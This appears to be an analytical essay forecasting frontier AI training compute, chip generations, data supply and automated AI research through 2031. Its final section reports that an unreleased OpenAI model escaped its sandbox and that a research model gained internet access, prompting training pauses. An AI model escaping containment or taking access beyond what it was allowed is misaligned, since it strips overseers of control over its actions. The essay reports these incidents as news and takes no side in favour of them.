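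OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the rest of the industry for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies had 15–20% of the world's working AI hardware at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. To keep quadrupling, they would then need total investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

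Even so, it predicts no "wall" in 2029, because companies that keep spending the same amount still add new, better accelerators to the ones they have.

There are weak signs that growth has begun to slow. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI finds some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull in sales before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In the plans Epoch AI had collected by June 2026, the largest site grows from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 to 3.7 million at the start of 2028, doubling about every ten months, though companies may announce larger sites before then. Some plans have also become faster. The largest site in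 2028 would be Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI had expected in 2025 to arrive only in late 2029 or 2030.

These figures make a halt before 2028 less likely than it seemed in 2025. But the difficulty Nesov described remains, because a budget that has already reached a trillion dollars has fewer doublings left.

### How large could a training run be in 2030?

Setting cost aside, Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It separately estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

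| Constraint | What might be available by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across many American sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Delays in communication | Today's types of network | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

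Electricity supply is the constraint most likely to limit growth first. A training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long. Power demand would then grow about 200-fold (5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3)), to roughly 6 gigawatts.

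EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, reached similar figures in *Scaling Intelligence: The Exponential Growth of AI's Power Needs* (2025), a white paper with forecasts from Epoch AI. The paper projects that the largest training run will need 1–2 gigawatts in 2028 and more than 4 in 2030. It assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, while hardware efficiency improves by 33–52% and runs lengthen by 10–20% annually. Better hardware and longer runs offset only part of the growth in compute, so power for the largest run must still grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year.

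Developers can't keep increasing training compute by lengthening runs for much longer. Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and this supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense, because their methods are out of date by the time they finish, and that developers will reach this length around 2027.

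Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also forecasts that compute, investment, data and energy use will keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists the most credible reasons growth could depart from this trend as a change in investors' mood, strict regulation, shortages of chips or power, and the automation of AI research. All of this work covers what is possible by 2030, so it neither confirms nor refutes a slowdown after that date.

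### Nesov's projection to 2031

Nesov's projection from 2026 covers the relevant years. He takes an estimate of the world's AI hardware, guesses what share a leading company will have, and assumes the company uses a quarter to a third of its share for pretraining. As before, he assumes three-month runs at 40% utilisation. The last column of the table is calculated from his inputs; he does not give these figures himself.

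| Year of model | Power for pretraining (gigawatts) | Accelerators | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | FLOP per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | H100 or Trainium2 | 1.3×10^27 | 0.4×10^28 |
| 2027 | 1 | Blackwell or Trainium2 | 6×10^27 | 0.65×10^28 |
| 2028 | 3 | Blackwell | 2×10^28 | 0.65×10^28 |
| 2029 | 5 | Rubin | 8×10^28 | 1.6×10^28 |
| 2030 | 7 | Rubin | 1×10^29 | 1.6×10^28 |
| 2031 | 11 | Feynman | 2.2×10^29 | 2.0×10^28 |

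In his latest forecast, compute grows almost fourfold a year from 2026 to 2028 and 2.2-fold a year from 2028 to 2031. This slowdown is much milder than the one in his 2025 argument, because he no longer assumes that spending stops. At the $50 billion per gigawatt he quoted in reply to a reader, 11 gigawatts would cost about $550 billion.

The power figures may be too high. The figure of 11 gigawatts for 2031 depends on one company having 40 gigawatts at the end of 2030. EPRI expected AI data centres in the whole United States to reach just over 50 gigawatts that year, which several companies would have to share. EPRI made its forecast in August 2025, before much of the recent growth in spending, so the company's capacity may fall between its share of EPRI's total and 40 gigawatts.

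The 11-fold rise in compute from 2028 to 2031, described in the first section, comes from 3.7 times as much power and about 3 times as much compute per gigawatt. That threefold gain is 1.44-fold a year, only slightly faster than the usual 1.34-fold growth in speed per watt. If a tenfold increase in effective compute brings a year of progress, the threefold gain brings about half a year, or 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The usual rate would have given a 2.4-fold gain over the same period, so only the remaining factor of 1.25, or about 1.5 points, counts towards the forecast.

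Most of the threefold gain in compute per gigawatt also comes early. Replacing Blackwell with Rubin raises it 2.4-fold, and Nesov expects that change in time for the 2029 model. Replacing Rubin with Feynman raises it only another 1.24-fold.

Almost all of Rubin's gain comes from Nvidia's decision to favour 8-bit arithmetic. If developers still trained in 16 bits, a gigawatt of Rubin would do just 1.1 times as much work as a gigawatt of Blackwell. But even with this redesign, hardware is improving only at about its usual rate. Without it, compute per gigawatt would rise about 1.4-fold in three years, well below the trend.

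### What would make the hardware gain large?

Nesov had to guess Feynman's speed and power use, so the next table varies his inputs and compares each result with the usual 2.4-fold gain over three years.

| Assumption | Compute per gigawatt, 2028 to 2031 | Factor beyond the usual trend | Index points beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov's guesses | 3.0× | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| The 2028 model uses Rubin instead of Blackwell | 1.24× | 0.5 | −4 |
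| Utilisation rises from 40% to 70% | 5.3× | 2.2 | 5 |
| Feynman is twice as fast for its power as he guesses | 6.1× | 2.5 | 6 |
| Both of the last two | 10.6× | 4.4 | 10 |
| Needed for a large gain | 24× | 10 | 15 |

Even if Feynman turned out twice as good as expected and engineers raised utilisation to 70%, the gain would fall short of the threshold. Reaching it would require compute per gigawatt to grow 2.9-fold every year. The gain also depends on the starting point, as the second row shows. If developers have enough Rubin racks for a large run in 2028, that model will be better and the later improvement smaller.

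Using more electricity could raise total compute by more than any of these changes, but that would not be a gain from better design. The same is true of training for nine months instead of three, which would triple the compute of the 2031 run on the same hardware.

Hardware's share of compute growth rises in this projection, but the share alone can mislead because it also rises when power grows more slowly. From 2026 to 2028, compute grows 15-fold and better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, which is 16% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. From 2028 to 2031, compute grows 11-fold and chips contribute a factor of three, or 46%. If the company could find only 5.5 gigawatts in 2031, compute would rise 5.5-fold and hardware's share would be 64%. With no extra power, compute would rise only threefold and the share would be 100%, although chips contribute the same threefold gain in all three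 cases. Better hardware could therefore be the main source of compute growth in the 2030s even if models improve more slowly than they do now.

### Is there enough text to train on?

Extra pretraining compute helps less when there is no new data to train on. The largest public collection of web pages, Common Crawl, held roughly 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of it low in quality. Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025, trained on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens respectively. Nesov's 2031 model would ideally train on 3,000 trillion tokens, 15 times the 200 trillion distinct tokens he assumes exist.

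Developers can train a model on the same data more than once. In experiments from 2023 that Nesov cites, repeating data up to about 5 times was nearly as good as using the same amount of new data, and repeating it up to about 15 times still helped somewhat. In one test, training twice on the better half of a dataset produced a better model than training once on the whole dataset.

Because Nesov splits the shortfall equally between repeating data and enlarging the model, his 2031 model sees its data 3.9 times and is 3.9 times as large as the ideal one. The Chinchilla law gives a rough idea of the cost:

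1. Being 3.9 times as large reduces the part of the loss due to model size by 37%.
2. Seeing 3.9 times fewer tokens than is ideal raises the part due to data by 47%.
3. The data part is slightly the larger of the two, so the reducible loss ends up about 9% higher.
4. With unlimited data, a run with 1.7 times less compute would have done as well.

The same calculation for 2028 gives a penalty of only 1.2. For each run, the table shows the compute that would give the same loss if data were unlimited.

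| | 2028 model (FLOP) | 2031 model (FLOP) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data | 2×10^28 | 2.2×10^29 | 11× |
| 200 trillion tokens, repeats as good as new data | 1.7×10^28 | 1.3×10^29 | 7.6× |
| 200 trillion tokens, no repetition | 1×10^28 | 3×10^28 | 3× |

Repeating training data preserves most of the benefit of the larger run, but an 11-fold increase in compute still has the effect of only about a 7.6-fold increase, or 13 index points over three years. That is close to the 11.5 points implied by the commenter's guess in the first section. These figures are only a rough guide because they rely on a scaling law fitted to much smaller models that use all their parameters for every token.

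Repetition might help less than this at full scale. The experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and one reader suspects that very large datasets already repeat many ideas, such as by explaining the same equation twenty times. Nesov replies that scaling laws already reflect this redundancy, because each improvement takes exponentially more data. Another reader adds that more text helps with rare subjects even when it contains no new ideas, because the model sees those subjects more often.

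The shortage could also be mild. Epoch AI estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, counting images, video and the benefit of repetition. Nesov's 2031 model would train on about 780 trillion, near the bottom of that range, so there would be no shortage if the supply were near the top.

Better hardware doesn't ease this problem and can make it worse, because larger runs and sparser models both need more data.

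### What slower growth would do to task length

Whitfill and colleagues offer the most explicit forecast of how a slowdown in compute would affect capabilities. If experiments are the only constraint on research, slower compute growth reduces algorithmic progress as well as the size of training runs. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

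If compute growth halves, growth in time horizons halves too, or falls by about 45% after allowing for OpenAI's growing staff. In Nesov's extreme case, where compute growth drops from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, a time horizon that now doubles every four months would take about 15 months to double.

For a less extreme case, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending plans from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that computing per dollar keeps improving at its past rate. Models would then reach 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029, on tasks that take a person a month. For 80% reliability on such tasks, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown. If extra compute also has diminishing returns, for which the team found weak evidence, even 50% reliability on week-long tasks would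 be delayed by seven years instead of two.

The model's dates are out of date because they assume that time horizons double every seven months, and growth has been faster than that. Spending has risen too, so more milestones may be reached before any slowdown. The model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more computing power. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected a milder slowdown, with limits on compute slowing the growth of time horizons "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms making up part of the difference. It also thought AI would probably automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

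If the proportional rule is roughly right, each hardware improvement would save developers more time during a slowdown. When compute grows 3.55-fold a year, doubling the speed of every accelerator saves about seven months, because compute would otherwise take that long to double. At 1.4-fold a year, it saves two years. The doubling would not improve the models any more than it would during faster growth.

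## Could changes in AI methods or in how training is run overturn the forecast?

The estimates so far assume that developers in 2030 will train models much as they do now. New methods could make the planned hardware either more or less useful, and safety pauses could leave some of it idle.

### From pretraining to generating text

Pretraining needs fast arithmetic and a network that spans the site. Inference begins with prefill, when arithmetic speed limits how quickly the model processes the user's text, and continues with decode, when memory speed limits how quickly it generates its answer. Reinforcement learning needs fast arithmetic, fast memory, and ordinary processors to check the results.

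Nvidia now plans to split decode between two kinds of chip. Attention has to read a separate cache for each conversation, so serving more users at once barely improves its utilisation. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model use the same weights for every user, so their utilisation rises with the number of tokens they receive. In sparser models each expert receives fewer tokens, so utilisation falls. Patel and colleagues describe a set-up in which accelerators handle attention and Groq chips hold the experts. This frees the accelerators' memory for caches, so they can serve more users and each expert gets more tokens. But every token has to travel to the Groq chips and back in each layer.

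These chips suit moderately large models better than giant ones. A Groq rack has 256 chips with 500 megabytes of memory each, or 128 gigabytes in total. That is enough for 128 billion parameters at 8 bits each. A model with 10 trillion parameters, the size Nesov considers justified in 2026, would fill about 78 racks. A 4-bit format, which Nvidia plans to add in the next revision, would halve the number of racks.

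For now, Groq chips add to training capacity by taking over decode work from accelerators, which can then be used for training. Samsung makes the chips on an older process and they contain no high-bandwidth memory, so they don't compete with accelerators for the two scarcest inputs. The LP40, planned for the Feynman generation, will compete for manufacturing capacity, because TSMC will make it on a version of the process that currently limits accelerator production. The competition may be mild if Feynman's accelerators have moved to a newer process by then.

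Google has split its eighth TPU generation into one chip for training, the TPU 8t, and another for inference. Each chip can omit features that only the other needs. But a company that buys too many inference chips can't easily use them for pretraining, whereas it can move general-purpose accelerators between training and inference within hours.

The high case for the remaining hardware gain multiplied all the gains together. That is too simple if generation comes to take most of the time, because 4-bit training and better utilisation speed up only the rest of the work. In the next table, which corrects this, everything except generation runs 3.15 times as fast (1.8 × 1.75), and the factor of two from linked memory stays the same.

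| Share of training time spent generating | Total gain if generation becomes 4 times as fast | Total gain if generation becomes 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.7 (12 points) | 7.6 (13 points) |
| 50% | 7.0 (13 points) | 9.6 (15 points) |
| 80% | 7.6 (13 points) | 13.9 (17 points) |

The shift alone adds about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The total passes the 15-point threshold only if specialised chips also make generation about ten times as fast, on top of the usual trend. Even then, the real gain would be smaller than this estimate, since reinforcement learning seems to improve capabilities less per unit of compute than pretraining does. The shift therefore raises the forecast only modestly. The evidence to look for before 2029 is a developer reporting that generation takes most of its training time and runs on inference chips.

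### New model designs

Several design changes would weaken the case for larger racks. Nesov's calculation reserves half of all memory for key-value caches. If a more memory-efficient form of attention shrank them to almost nothing, a GB300 rack could fill its 20 terabytes with weights and serve a model of 40 trillion parameters instead of 20 trillion at the same target speed. The largest model that Kyber racks can serve would then fit in two GB300 racks instead of four, so developers would get part of the new racks' benefit from hardware they already own.

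Looped models reuse some of their layers, so they need less memory capacity. They don't reduce memory traffic, because a large model's layers don't fit on the chip and the accelerator has to read them again on every loop. If looped models became common, fast memory would remain as valuable as before, and very large linked memory would matter less.

Training across distant sites affects the network instead. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets each group of accelerators train separately for about 500 steps before they combine their results. For Nesov's 2028 model, the saving would be enormous:

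1. At 2 bytes per parameter, 240 trillion parameters take up 480 terabytes.
2. With a step every 0.6 seconds, exchanging them after every step would require 800 terabytes per second between sites.
3. Exchanging them every 500 steps, or every five minutes, would require 1.6 terabytes per second, which a single pair of optical fibres can carry.

The original experiments used models of at most 400 million parameters, so the method may not work as well for a model 600,000 times as large. If it does, companies could combine several existing sites for one run and would depend less on giant sites with very fast networks. Models would improve, but the gains would come from the method and the extra accelerators.

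All three changes therefore count against the forecast. If a frontier model trained on older racks or across several distant sites matched its rivals, that would show the changes are happening.

### The hardware lottery

Developers' choice of AI designs depends partly on the chips they have. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had most of the key ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the networks ran badly on ordinary processors, and researchers largely ignored them until people began using graphics chips. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did similar work with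 a few graphics chips.

Hooker worried that specialisation would make the hardware lottery worse, because chips built for today's networks make those networks cheaper to run but don't help other designs. She cites capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, whose unusual operations run slowly on such chips. If an accelerator runs transformers four times as efficiently as some new design, the new design has to need less than a quarter of the compute for switching to save money.

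The barrier is probably low for changes close to the transformer. Mixture of experts, looping and attention variants that need less compute still consist mostly of multiplying large matrices, which accelerators do best. The barrier is higher for designs that access memory irregularly or in which intermediate results determine which computation runs next. Patel and colleagues note that Groq's chips suit fixed, predictable work, which is why Nvidia runs attention on its accelerators instead. No one knows how many better designs the hardware lottery has shut out, because researchers drop unpromising ideas early and rarely publish them.

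The hardware lottery makes a mismatch between chips and models less likely, because developers who can buy only transformer hardware will mostly build transformers. The planned chips will therefore probably suit the models of 2030, but overall progress may be slower than it could have been. A warning sign before 2029 would be a design that repeatedly beats transformers for the same number of FLOP but costs more to train.

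### AI systems that speed up AI research

A much larger threat to the forecast is that AI systems might improve algorithms so quickly that hardware hardly matters. Better models raise research output, which improves algorithms, which produces better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this loop would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more computing power or more researchers. It would do so if each point gained on the ECI led to at least one more.

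Their rough calibration has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so 15% more research effort yields about 15% more efficient algorithms.
2. Across models in Epoch AI's data, ECI rises by about 6.5 × ln(k) points when effective compute grows by a factor k. An increase of 15% therefore adds about one point.
3. So the loop sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

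Step 2 also provides a check on the value of hardware. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 × ln(10) = 15 points, which matches the rule of one year of progress per tenfold increase.

Recent gains fall short of 15% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Even if all of that gain is real, it amounts to only 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and research needs more than labour. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would amount to 4% per point.

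But the threshold is only as reliable as the figures used to calculate it. One estimate they cite puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, and using it in step 1 lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Two limits on automated research

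Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power. This calculation combines the two. A self-sustaining explosion requires both to improve quickly. If capability lags, the tasks that only humans can do limit the pace of research, but as capability grows, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks unless efficiency also improves.

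For each one, Tadepalli calculates a return, which must exceed 1:

efficiency return = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

- 0.92 is the yearly growth in efficiency and 0.86 the growth in research staff, both as natural logarithms (2.5-fold and 2.4-fold).
- 1.93 is the growth of METR's time horizon, also as a logarithm, and 0.46 is the share of it due to software.
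- 1.31 describes how quickly a longer horizon reduces the work left for humans. Each doubling automates about 60% of what remains.
- 0.61 measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

Both returns exceed 1, but the first only barely. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against treating this figure as a probability, since the ranges are partly a matter of judgement. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of cases, which is a more robust result.

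In Tadepalli's model, the supply of automated research is efficiency multiplied by computing power, so doubling the speed of inference chips helps as much as doubling efficiency. Faster inference chips therefore ease the tighter limit. But one doubling would not be enough to make the automated research loop self-sustaining, and the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

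### Would software gains make hardware more valuable or less?

If the loop sharply speeds up algorithmic progress before 2029, hardware gains will look small by comparison. When algorithms improve threefold a year, they take about 15 months to match a fourfold hardware gain. If they improved a hundredfold a year, they would take less than four months. The hardware would still add its 9 points, but that would be far less than a year of progress.

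The opposite could happen if AI systems produce more ideas than developers can test, because each idea needs an experiment and experiments need accelerators. Cunningham and colleagues add that some better algorithms may help only in large training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. In an extreme version of the Cunningham model, better algorithms stop helping once they need more training compute than is available, and further progress requires more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. This resembles Hooker's lottery, and it implies that researchers short of computing power might look for and find different algorithms.

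The direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI development is mixed so far. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 of computing each to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made very fast. The AI models contributed little, The Decoder reports. The human contributors had needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% of improvement. This fits Cunningham and Shetty (2026), *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, which likens AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. However, UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) relays a METR finding from November that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast because of AI assistance.

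The speed of progress alone, even a doubling of the pace, is a poor test of whether the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a similar model that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive test of which side is right. Companies could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most said computing power would help more, automated research would raise the value of post-2029 hardware. If most said researchers would, AI systems could do the extra research work, and software would probably improve faster than hardware. Present evidence makes the second outcome a serious possibility, and it is the most likely way for models to become much better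 after 2029 for reasons unrelated to chip design.

### AI in chip design

AI could also improve the hardware directly, but its known contributions are small. Genewein and colleagues mention that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best versions, found circuit improvements in production chips. In the best-known case, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit intended for a future TPU. Google has also used an earlier system, AlphaChip, to arrange the components of several generations of TPUs, but outside researchers dispute whether it does better than conventional software.

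Both systems improve parts of a chip whose overall design comes from engineers. A larger effect would probably come too late for Feynman, which Nvidia plans to ship in 2028. AI may shorten design and testing, but it can't do much to shorten the years needed to build a chip factory. AI-assisted design therefore raises the forecast only slightly, mostly for models after 2031. That judgement would change if a company took a new accelerator from first plans to shipment in a year. Nvidia's first joint design with Groq seems to need two and a half to three years.

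### Pauses in training

In 2026 developers left some hardware idle for safety reasons. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October after tightening security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The second pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

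Anthropic's delay is longer and was still in force in early December. The company has put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says no incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January. It also reports that smaller-scale research continues, so the accelerators aren't all idle.

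Anthropic has also begun to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN notes that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. If a company released a model every three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen each research cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would double it.

Pauses this short barely affect a forecast for 2031. At 15 points a year, a six-week pause loses 1.7 points and an 11-day pause less than half a point. A longer pause could make progress after 2029 look more impressive. If a company postponed its 2028 flagship by a year and trained it on Rubin instead of Blackwell, it would get 2.4 times as much compute per gigawatt. The extra compute would add nearly 6 points, which would appear in 2029 or 2030.

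A lasting limit on capability, however, would overturn the forecast if governments enforced it and models reached it, because better hardware would then make models cheaper but not more capable. UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become. Signs of an enforced limit before 2029 would be a law that ties training or release to a capability limit, or finished sites that go many months without a frontier run. Whether Anthropic starts pretraining in January will be an early but minor indication.
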